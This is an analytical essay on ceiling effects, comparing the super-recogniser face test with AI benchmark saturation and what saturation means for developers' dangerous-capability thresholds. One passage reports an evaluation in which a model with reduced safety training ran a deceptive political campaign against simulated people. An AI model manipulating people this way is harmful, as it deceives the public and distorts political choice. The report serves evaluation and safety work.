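The placeholder threshold of 95 remained in use. Robertson et al. (2019), in *Super recognisers show an advantage for other race*, call a minimum of 95 out of 102 a conservative definition and cite the 2016 norms for it, although 95 is just below the cut-off of 95.36. The super-recognisers of 2012 averaged 95, so a one-point change in the threshold could reclassify a good part of such a group. The choice of norms matters even more, since someone who scores 97 qualifies under the British norms but not under the 2012 ones.

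Luck also affects who passes. Combining the reliability estimates for the four sections puts the reliability of the whole test at about 0.89. For a person drawn from the general population who scores 96, the best estimate of their long-run average is then

70.7 + 0.89 × (96 − 70.7) ≈ 93

This is below the cut-off. People who narrowly pass once will therefore tend to do a little worse on their next attempt, because good luck helped some of them pass. The expected drop is smaller for someone with other evidence of exceptional ability.

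Such evidence usually begins with people's own reports, since most super-recognisers come forward after seeing the subject in the media. Bobak and colleagues asked their 254 participants to rate their general ability with faces, and these ratings correlated at only 0.30 with scores on the extended form. Scores had almost no relation (0.04) to how often people said they recognised faces they had seen only briefly. The four volunteers of 2009 were right about themselves, but ordinary people seem to have little insight into how good they are. A claim of exceptional ability is therefore a reason to test someone, but it does little to settle a borderline result.

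Bobak and colleagues therefore recommend several tests, to see whether the same people keep doing well. The perception test from 2009 is poorly suited to this because ordinary test-takers' scores vary too much for exceptional people to stand out. It has plenty of room at the top, since a perfect performance means no errors and the British group averaged 37.6. But two standard deviations better than that average would be 8.4 errors or fewer, and none of the participants achieved that. The super-recognisers of 2012 averaged 24.7 errors, less than one standard deviation better than the British average.

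Researchers still disagree about how to identify super-recognisers. Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021), in *When two fields collide*, trace this to two groups with different interests. Neuropsychologists want to understand the full range of human face recognition, while forensic researchers want to know who would be useful to the police and security services. The two groups define and select super-recognisers differently, which Bate and colleagues argue holds back theoretical progress.

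### Ranking super-recognisers against one another

Separating super-recognisers from other people is easier than ranking them against each other, because the differences are larger. On the 2016 norms, a super-recogniser scores between 96 and 102, so the test has only seven possible scores for all of them.

Luck accounts for much of the variation within that range. Suppose someone averages 96 over many sittings, with one mistake on the first 72 items and five on the last 30. Their score would vary between sittings with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. For two such people, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points, so their scores would have to differ by more than six points, the width of the whole range, before the difference looked reliable. The error is smaller for people who rarely make mistakes, so a score of 102 probably does reflect more ability than a score of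 96, but a difference between 98 and 100 is very little evidence of a difference in ability.

The 2012 results also gave no sign of differences in ability among the super-recognisers. Their scores on the fourth section had a standard deviation of 1.9, whereas chance alone would have produced about 2.3 if they had all been equally able and the items equally hard. This doesn't prove that they were equal, because the group was small, items of uneven difficulty would reduce the spread due to chance, and choosing people for their high scores also narrows the spread.

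More items of the same difficulty would help, but the test would need many of them. Two super-recognisers might expect 23 and 26 correct answers on the 30 hard items, a gap of about one standard error. Widening the gap to two standard errors would take nearly 120 hard items, about four times as many as Russell added.

Dunn, who helped develop the later and much harder UNSW Face Test, told Medical Xpress (2020) that super-recognisers are difficult to tell apart on traditional face tests because they "max out at 100 per cent". This exaggerates their scores on the extended form, where the 2012 group averaged 93%, but they are still difficult to tell apart when their scores lie within a few points of each other.

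A longer test would still produce only one ranking, and there may be no single ranking of super-recognisers. Bate et al. (2019) gave 30 police officers several tests of face memory and face matching (judging whether two pictures show the same person). The top performers on combined scores from related tests differed from those on single tests, and some officers were outstanding at memory but not at matching, or the reverse. The top performers also changed depending on whether the person to be found was present or absent. Every item in the Cambridge test includes one of the six men, so the test can't identify people who are especially good at noticing that nobody they know is there.

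## How AI benchmarks become saturated

The original form of the face test was too easy for super-recognisers from the start, whereas AI benchmarks usually start out hard and become too easy as models improve. The same questions can therefore distinguish well between frontier models one year and fail to distinguish between their successors the next.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the ceiling. That ceiling may be below 100%, for instance if the answer key contains errors.

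If the top models get similar scores well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Five models might all get about 40% because they share a weakness, or because the test is too noisy to show how they differ. Harder items would help little, since the models already fail many of the existing ones. The benchmark needs more items of medium difficulty, or a new kind of model. Stagnation has ended before when developers introduced models that reason at length or use tools.

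It is hard to know in advance whether a plateau will last. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined the scores of about 7,000 versions of language models on six benchmarks. For each amount of computing power used in a model's initial training, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed, and checked whether later models stayed within that limit. Later models largely stayed within it on four benchmarks, so newer training methods had hardly raised the best scores at a given amount of computing power. In mathematics the limit kept rising. A plateau in mathematics is therefore more likely to be temporary, at least among the openly downloadable models that supplied most of the data.

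A benchmark is not necessarily saturated when models reach human level. If people average 80% on a test and three models score 84%, 89% and 95%, all three are above human level, but the test still distinguishes between them. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation for this reason, and because many benchmarks lack reliable human scores.

When a benchmark is saturated, models' scores bunch near the maximum. This can happen because the models have mastered the task or because the test is shallow, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

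### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the closeness of the top scores into a number between 0 and 1. They start with the standard error of each model's score s, written as a fraction:

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n_eff), where n_eff = n^α

Here n is the number of questions and n_eff is the effective number, which the exponent α (alpha) controls. With α = 1, every question counts, and the formula is the ordinary one for the standard error of a percentage. The default, α = 0.5, takes the square root, so 400 questions count as 20. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. Without this adjustment, the largest would have standard errors so small that they would hardly ever count as saturated.

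The next step takes the gap between the first and the fifth model and divides it by the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/√(SE₁² + SE₅²)

The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models in standard errors. The index is 1 when the two models tie, 0.37 when they are one standard error apart and 0.02 when they are two apart. Values from 0.01 up to 0.3 count as low saturation, values from 0.7 as high and values from 0.9 as very high.

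Suppose a benchmark has 198 questions, the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best scores 91%. This example is invented but realistic. GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test, has 198 questions, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi reports that Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated now that a later model scores 94%.

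| α | Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 37.2 points | 0.08 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 0.5 (default) | 14 | 9.9 points | 0.30 | 0.91 | Very high |
| 1 | 198 | 2.6 points | 1.14 | 0.28 | Low |

The scores, which are the evidence about the models, are the same in every row. The label goes from very high to low only because the assumption about how much each question counts changes.

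With the default α = 0.5, a three-point gap at these scores would take about 378,000 questions to reach two standard errors, compared with about 615 by the ordinary formula.

But the label in the last row is misleading too. A gap of 1.14 standard errors is well short of 1.96, the usual threshold for a reliable difference, so the two models are still statistically alike. Even if five models were equally able and had independent errors, the best and worst scores would differ by chance by about 1.6 standard errors on average, which corresponds to an index of 0.07. With α = 1, five such models would therefore typically be labelled "low saturation". The default partly makes up for this by exaggerating the errors, although that isn't the reason the researchers give for it.

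The formula also treats the two models' results as independent, even though both models answered the same questions and probably got many of the same ones wrong. Comparing them question by question would usually give a smaller error, but the index uses only total scores.

A larger problem is that the index doesn't test the second condition in the definition. It uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, gets an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like stagnation, but LiveBench still counts among the benchmarks with very high saturation.

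### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 documents in which major developers had reported test results between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that had clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards and appeared in at least five reports, then added others to fill gaps, such as benchmarks in several languages. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of the final 60, and a second person reviewed each entry.

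By the default index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high, which is why the study reports that nearly half are saturated. This count depends heavily on α. When the researchers raised α from 0.5 to 1, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks kept the same label. Raising α can only lower the index, so the number of saturated benchmarks would fall. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two settings. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

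Larger test sets had lower saturation, even after the researchers took age and other properties into account. Part of this relationship is built into the formula for the index. If the invented benchmark had 16 times as many questions and the same scores, its index would drop from 0.91 to 0.69, which is only moderate. A longer test does measure small differences more precisely, so this effect isn't merely an artefact, but it doesn't show that longer tests keep their headroom for longer.

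Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but even among those released in the previous two years, 43% already had high saturation, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The trend with age was not statistically significant by itself, though age and size were the two most consistent predictors in the analysis of all the properties together. The researchers suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to any fixed target, even without training on the test questions. The data also fit a simpler explanation, that models have become more capable and older tests are easier.

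Two common safeguards gave no clear protection:

- **Private test sets.** Keeping the questions secret should stop models from memorising the answers. The researchers found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private. If none of those four had been saturated, the result would still have had about a 6% probability of arising by chance. The study can't tell us whether secrecy helps.
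- **Open-ended answers.** A model that has to write its own answer can't pick the right option by elimination. The study compared 31 open-ended benchmarks with 28 that offer fixed options, and the two groups were of similar age. They were about equally saturated. This is better evidence, though groups of this size would have to differ by roughly 26 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

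Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of comparable age, which is mildly encouraging for writing harder items. Benchmarks in several languages were also less saturated, but the researchers attribute this mostly to their being 16 months younger on average.

The data have other weaknesses. Leaderboards are often out of date, developers choose which results to publish, and some of the recorded details are wrong. For instance, the study's example data list GPQA Diamond with 564 questions instead of 198. Correcting this would only raise its index from 0.80 to 0.88 and leave it in the same category.

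### What a tied leaderboard hides

Models that tie on one benchmark can be far apart on another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models from ten developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The five best coding models were within 1.3 percentage points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, about half a standard error, but were spread over 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond. Five equally able models would show a spread that wide by chance only about one time in twenty.

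So these models probably do differ in scientific reasoning, but they may still be equal in programming. The best programming scores were also only around 80%, which looks more like stagnation than saturation, unless flaws in the benchmark put its true ceiling not far above that.

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) provides a clearer case of a hidden difference. The Indian model Sarvam-105B scores 98.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. That would have put it third on the leaderboard that Akhtar and colleagues used, where the top five models ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, it scores 11.2%, compared with 64.7% for the best frontier model in the comparison. The two tests cover different subjects and most of the figures come from the developers themselves,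 but a gap of more than 50 points is too large for that to explain. A near-perfect score on MATH-500 therefore shows that a model is competent but gives very little information about how close it is to the frontier.

Agarwal and Jain also found that none of the four frontier developers they surveyed still report results on MATH-500 or on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. Readers therefore no longer have current frontier scores to compare with weaker models' scores on these tests.

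### Saturated tests and safety thresholds

Saturation is a more serious problem when a developer relies on a test to decide whether a model is dangerous. The developer sets a threshold for some ability and promises stronger safeguards for any model that crosses it. It then looks for tasks that any model with that ability should be able to do. If a new model tries these tasks and fails, the developer can conclude that the model is below the threshold.

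Passing a test for a dangerous ability is much less informative than failing it. The tasks are usually easier than the dangerous ability, so a model can complete them all and still lack it. Like a perfect score on the Cambridge Face Memory Test, a pass only sets a lower bound on ability. Once new models routinely pass, evaluators can no longer use the test to show that any of them lacks the dangerous ability.

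This happened with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. One of the company's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. To rule this out, the company had tested its models on a set of AI research tasks, and Opus 4.6 passed most of them. It sped up the training of a small language model 34 times, when 4 times was enough to pass. It scored 0.61 on a broader set of research tasks. A score below 0.60 would have made the company confident that the model had not crossed the threshold. Opus 4.6 still fell short on a few tasks, including the harder part of writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer helped to rule out the threshold and said it would probably stop using them.

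Anthropic uses "saturated" more loosely than Akhtar and colleagues define it. In one task, Opus 4.6 had to speed up a piece of low-level code, which has no maximum score. It reached a 427-fold speedup with experimental software around it and a 190-fold speedup with the standard set-up. Anthropic had estimated that a 300-fold speedup represents about 40 hours of expert work, but gave no estimate for larger speedups. The score could keep rising, but nobody had worked out what a higher score would mean for a job that involves projects lasting weeks. Anthropic also described all its cybersecurity tests as saturated, even though the model scored 66% on one of them.

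Because the tests were no longer informative, the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model, given better software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two thought it was already possible. The company then contacted the five who had disagreed with the majority. All five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported the result as none out of 16.

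Anthropic had reason to check those five answers, because several were inconsistent with what the same people had said elsewhere in the survey. But it describes no similar follow-up with the eleven who had said no, so the checking could only make the result more reassuring. Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". As a precaution, it prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, in line with what its policy requires above the threshold.

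The same document describes a test with headroom left, a trial of biological risk in which experts planned a difficult laboratory procedure with help from Opus 4.6. Their plans contained 6.6 critical errors on average, and the company would have been concerned by an average below 1.8. The result is evidence that the model's capability is below the threshold, because the test left room for a more capable model to do better.

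Harder items could also restore this kind of evidence for AI research. Employees said that Opus 4.6 struggled to manage week-long tasks on its own, so there was still work it would have failed at. Such work is difficult to turn into a test. Anthropic wrote that it might build longer tasks, but might also have to rely more on expert judgement.

A saturated test can leave a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, describes a test in which a model runs a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media. Anthropic tested a version of the model with reduced safety training to see what it could do if it didn't refuse. That version scored 29.5 out of 32 points in one scenario and 28.5 in the other. Anthropic had introduced this form of the test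 with Claude Opus 5, which scored 23.5 and 26.

The new scores were in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and Claude had simulated the people being manipulated.

The test's use of simulated people is a more serious objection than its saturation. A score near the maximum does not show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, but it does not suggest that the ability is lower than it appears. Success with simulated people, however, may not carry over to real ones. Harder campaigns against the same simulated targets would raise the test's ceiling without resolving that doubt.

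## What happened when AI benchmarks were made harder

Benchmark makers can respond to a ceiling effect in three ways. They can add harder items to the old ones, as Russell did with the face test, replace the benchmark with a new one, or keep only the hard items. Adding items keeps old and new results comparable on the original items. Replacing the benchmark lets its makers change anything, but a lower score may then mean either that the new test is harder or that it covers something else. Keeping only the hard items requires no new questions, so it can't raise the ceiling above the hardest of the old ones.

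### Appending: FrontierMath's fourth tier

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI keeps mostly private. It started in November 2024 with three tiers, ranging from difficult undergraduate problems to exploratory research for an early doctoral student. Leading models solved less than 2% of these problems, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch added Tier 4 in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems, typically by spending a few weeks on a research project and condensing the result into a question whose answer a computer can check.

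Like Russell, Epoch AI added new items to an existing test, in this case 50 problems alongside the original 300, as its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes. But models were still scoring well below the maximum on FrontierMath when Epoch extended it, while the best people had already reached the ceiling of the test Russell extended. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that three months later, the best single run had solved 29% of FrontierMath, and 57% of the problems had been solved in at least one run by any model.

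Epoch publishes two of the Tier 4 problems and scores models on the others. In June 2026, it corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*), which reduced the number of scored problems from 48 to 41.

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% (3 of 48) |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% (6 of 48) |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% (9 of 48) |
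| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% (15 of 48) |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% (18 of 48) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% (40 of 41) |

Better models account for only part of the climb. The corrections made some previously unsolvable problems solvable, and in November 2025 Epoch raised the limit on how much text a model could produce per problem tenfold, because more and more models were reaching it.

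FrontierMath Tier 4 began with a floor effect. AI World reported that o4-mini led at the time with three problems solved, while Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 had solved none. Scores later rose to the middle of the range, where items are most informative, but 48 problems are too few to separate models with similar scores. If two models each solve about half the problems, their scores must differ by 20 percentage points for the difference to be reliable. GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over Gemini 3 Pro, which Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* calls a substantial jump, is 1.4 standard errors.

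Problems that are much harder for mathematicians were only somewhat harder for models, although Epoch once warned on its website that AI might not solve some of them for decades, according to 量子位. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% of those in the new Tier 4, as Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports. That gap is 1.6 standard errors, so Tier 4 may have been hardly any harder for this model. Russell's items were clearly harder for people. The British group got 79% of the first 72 items right and 45% of the last 30.

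OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 old Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Early records suggest that this access did not help its models, which solved more of the 20 problems that Epoch had withheld. GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 shared problems and ten of the 20 withheld ones, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved seven of the shared problems and eleven of the withheld ones.

The latest scores come from OpenAI's announcement of its September model, *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra scored 97.6%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 (both 87.8%), GPT-5.6 Sol (83.0%) and Claude Opus 5 (73.2%). Of the 41 problems, Astra failed one and the two Fable models failed five each. That four-problem lead is 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is 3.3 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance.

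Epoch now calls Tier 4 saturated, according to 量子位, because Astra solved the last previously unsolved problem. Tier 4 would not yet count as saturated on Akhtar and colleagues' index, because these five models are still far from a tie. The index is about 0.18 with the default setting, which counts as low. The tier can therefore still rank weaker models, but a model stronger than Astra could outscore Astra by only one problem. The new headroom lasted less than 14 months for the best model. Ordinary people still scored far below the maximum on Russell's section of the face test seven years after he added it.

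Epoch AI had its next set ready two days before Astra's release. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. The set therefore didn't separate GPT-5.5 from three much stronger models that had solved more than 80% of Tier 4. Astra's lead of two problems could also easily be due to chance. In further attempts with larger budgets, which don't count towards the score, Astra brought its total to five problems at a cost of over $220,000. That month's frontier models thus scored close to the ceiling on Tier 4 and close to the floor on the Erdős problems, so neither set could distinguish well between them.

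### Replacing: MMLU-Pro and the ARC-AGI series

MMLU, from 2020, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with four options per question. Its 2024 replacement, MMLU-Pro, leaves out easy and faulty questions, adds harder ones that require more reasoning, and has as many as ten options per question. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro. Its lead over the older GPT-4 Turbo grew from about one percentage point to nine. A nine-point lead on more than 12,000 questions is far larger than chance would explain.

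The extra answer options account for little of GPT-4o's 16-point drop. If GPT-4o knew the answers to 85% of the MMLU questions and guessed on the others, going from four options to ten would have lowered its score by only about two points. The rest of the drop must come from harder questions or more tempting wrong answers.

By mid-2026 the top models clustered above 89% on MMLU-Pro, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Updates Frontier Benchmarks After Latest Model Releases*. GPT-4o had scored at that level on the original MMLU when MMLU-Pro appeared, so scores took about two years to return to it on the harder test. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists MMLU-Pro as a legacy test in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

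ARC-AGI is a series of reasoning tests. The ARC Prize Foundation builds a new generation as models master the previous one. The first two generations consist of puzzles on coloured grids, in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. OpenAI's announcement gives scores on all three generations. The Next Web (2026) confirms the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in the last column.

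| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 97.5% | 90.0% | no score |
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | no score |
| Distance from best to worst | 1.0 points | 5.8 points | 92.1 points |

Models one point apart on the oldest test are more than 90 points apart on the newest. The item response curve predicts this pattern when a test goes from far too easy to about the right difficulty, although ARC-AGI-3 is also a different kind of test from its predecessors.

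The size of the last gap depends heavily on the software between the model and the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two set-ups. In the standard one, which is the same for every developer, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one request to the next, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. The other set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and there Astra reached 99.9%, about 37 points higher. Even the lower score is about twice that of Opus 5.

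The two set-ups also demonstrate a ceiling effect. ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. In the standard set-up, the six scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the hidden reasoning preserved, they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 45.2 percentage points to 3.2.

Scores have neared the ceiling faster on each new version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. The first version took about five years, until OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and within 18 months several models scored about 90% or above. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and took six months (Willison, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*).

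ARC Prize had expected ARC-AGI-3 to last longer because it scores players on how few actions they need as well as on whether they succeed. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the human baseline. Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Two models that both score 99.9% could still differ widely in how many actions they take, so ARC Prize could compare them without making new games. It is instead considering new subjects for the next generation, including open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.

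A benchmark maker can also keep the format and replace only the items. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI then built a version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The gap between the models grew from 21.5 to 33.5 points, and Astra's score was no longer at the ceiling. The new vulnerabilities may not be harder, though. OpenAI built the set because the older ones might have been in the models' training data, and removing that advantage would lower scores even if the difficulty stayed the same.

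### Selecting: BIG-Bench Hard, HLE-Diamond and CritPt v2

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. In 2022 Google researchers picked out 23 on which no model had yet beaten the average human rater, and called them BIG-Bench Hard. When they asked models to reason step by step before answering, one model beat the average rater on 17 of the 23. Most of the tasks had been hard for models that had to answer immediately, and choosing tasks by current models' low scores doesn't show whether they will stay hard. Within about two years the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard.

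BIG-Bench Extra Hard, released in 2025, replaced each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with a new, harder one meant to test a similar skill. The best ordinary model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%, on an average that gives extra weight to a model's weakest tasks. The new tasks clearly separated the two types of model but left the ordinary models near the floor.

HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on it, at 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%. For the full exam, OpenAI lists Fable 5.1 at 65.0%, above its HLE-Diamond score, and Astra at 57.2%, below its HLE-Diamond score. The models could use tools only on the full exam, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they give no clear sign that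 the refined set is much harder.

Opus 5.5 and Astra both score 78% on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond. The difference in their overall scores comes entirely from the knowledge half, where Opus 5.5 scores 58% and Astra scores 50%, a gap of 2.5 standard errors.

Artificial Analysis made CritPt v2 harder only by removing easy questions. It ran seven frontier models five times each on 70 research-level physics questions. All seven models answered 30 of them correctly every time, so the firm dropped those and kept the other 40. On the remaining questions, Astra scores 72%, GPT-6.1 Sol 69% and Claude Opus 5.5 61%.

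Dropping the 30 questions made the gaps look bigger without making them any more reliable. Suppose that Astra and Opus 5.5 would each have answered all 30 correctly, as the seven models did. Their scores on all 70 questions would then be

Astra: (30 + 0.72 × 40)/70 = 84.0%

Opus 5.5: (30 + 0.61 × 40)/70 = 77.7%

The gap between the two models is 6.3 points on the full set of 70 questions and 11 points on the hard subset of 40, but both equal 4.4 questions. The standard error in points grows by the same factor of 70/40, because the 30 questions that both models always get right add no random variation to their scores. Dropping those 30 questions saves time and money but provides no new information about the leading models. It can lose information about weaker models, which might have failed some of them.

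### Why the open-weight gap grew in the Intelligence Index

Selection does have an effect when a test counts towards an average, because the bigger gap in points then carries more weight. The CritPt subset is one of nine tests in the Intelligence Index, the weighted average that Artificial Analysis uses to compare models. Version 5 of the index, from 27 October 2026, combines several remedies. It adds FrontierCode 2.0, in which models change real open-source software, and Terminal-Bench-Science, in which they carry out research tasks. These two tests carry 30% of the weight. HLE-Diamond, the CritPt subset and a revised version of the knowledge test AA-Omniscience together carry 35%. Four tests kept from the previous version carry the remaining 35%, and three older tests were removed.

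Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. The highest score on version 4.1.1 in OpenAI's September list was 65.7, so the new version created some headroom. The larger change was in the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), which grew from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on the new version, where Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 46.

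The 12-point gap understates how far open-weight models trailed, because Kimi's developer had not yet released it for download. The best downloadable models scored 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and below the score of Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

The published scores show where most of the 12 points come from. In the table, each test's contribution is the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi multiplied by the test's weight. The contribution for FrontierCode 2.0 is a minimum because Kimi scored at most 28%, the best open-weight score, which another model achieved.

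| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | at least 2.7 points |
| CritPt v2 hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |
| These four together | 50% | | | at least 11.2 points |

Nearly the whole gap between Kimi and Opus 5.5 comes from four new or revised tests. The other five tests carry half of the index's weight but together add only about one point to the gap, give or take a point for rounding. These five include all the unchanged tests, so Kimi is still almost level with Opus 5.5 on that part of the index. They also include AA-Omniscience, where Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions and added new ones, but models scored only about 2 points lower on average.

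The added difficulty from selecting CritPt questions accounts for little of the change. Even if Kimi had answered all 30 dropped questions correctly, the full set would have contributed 0.9 points instead of 1.6, and the difference would be smaller if it had failed some of them.

Running the same model at different effort settings gives a rough estimate of how much the new version stretches differences on the index as a whole. Between its lowest and highest settings, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score varied by 20 points on version 4.3 and 29 on version 5. GPT-6.1 Sol's varied by 10 points on version 4.3 and 20 on version 5. The models had not changed, so the new version stretches differences by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. At that rate, a gap of 3 points would grow to between 4.5 and 6, at most half of the observed 12. Extra effort may help more on long tasks, in which case even this estimate overstates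 the effect of difficulty.

Changed content probably explains much of the rest. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science both require a model to work through tasks in a computer terminal, and they are about equally hard for the best models, with top scores of 67% and 63%. But Kimi has the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and is 29 points behind the leader on Terminal-Bench-Science. Changing the balance between the two tests could therefore shrink or widen the open-weight gap without any change in difficulty.

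Keeping questions or answers private is a less likely cause of the gap, because the gap is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public. Artificial Analysis points out that 60% of the index now depends on private questions or withheld answers, which would lower the scores of models that had trained on public ones.

### Separating the leaders from each other

Russell's items separated super-recognisers from other people much better than from one another. Similarly, the harder AI tests separate the leading model from the best open-weight model much better than from the runner-up. The next table gives both gaps in standard errors.

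| Test | Questions | Best score | Runner-up | Best open-weight model | Lead over runner-up | Lead over open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 46% | 42% | 28% | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 63% | 59% | 34% | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| CritPt v2 hard subset | 40 | 72% | 69% | 45% | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 68% | 64% | 37% | 1.9 | 14.6 |

These figures are conservative because they don't account for the repeated attempts on the first three tests or for all models having answered the same questions. Even if every attempt counted as separate evidence, the first three leads over the runner-up would still be below 1.2. On HLE-Diamond, a question-by-question comparison might well show a reliable difference.

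The new index did little to separate leading models that had been close before. In September, GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three weeks later, GPT-6.1 Sol came within one point of Astra (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol*, 2026). On version 5, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol are two points apart. On Epoch's scale, which combines many benchmarks, they were also one point apart in October, at 169 and 168.

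The video game Slay the Spire allows a cleaner comparison, because players can raise the difficulty while the game stays largely the same. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models win over 90% of runs at the basic setting, with Astra winning 98%. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% and Astra 17%, while the other models Epoch tested win almost none, so the added difficulty separates these two from the rest but leaves them close to each other.

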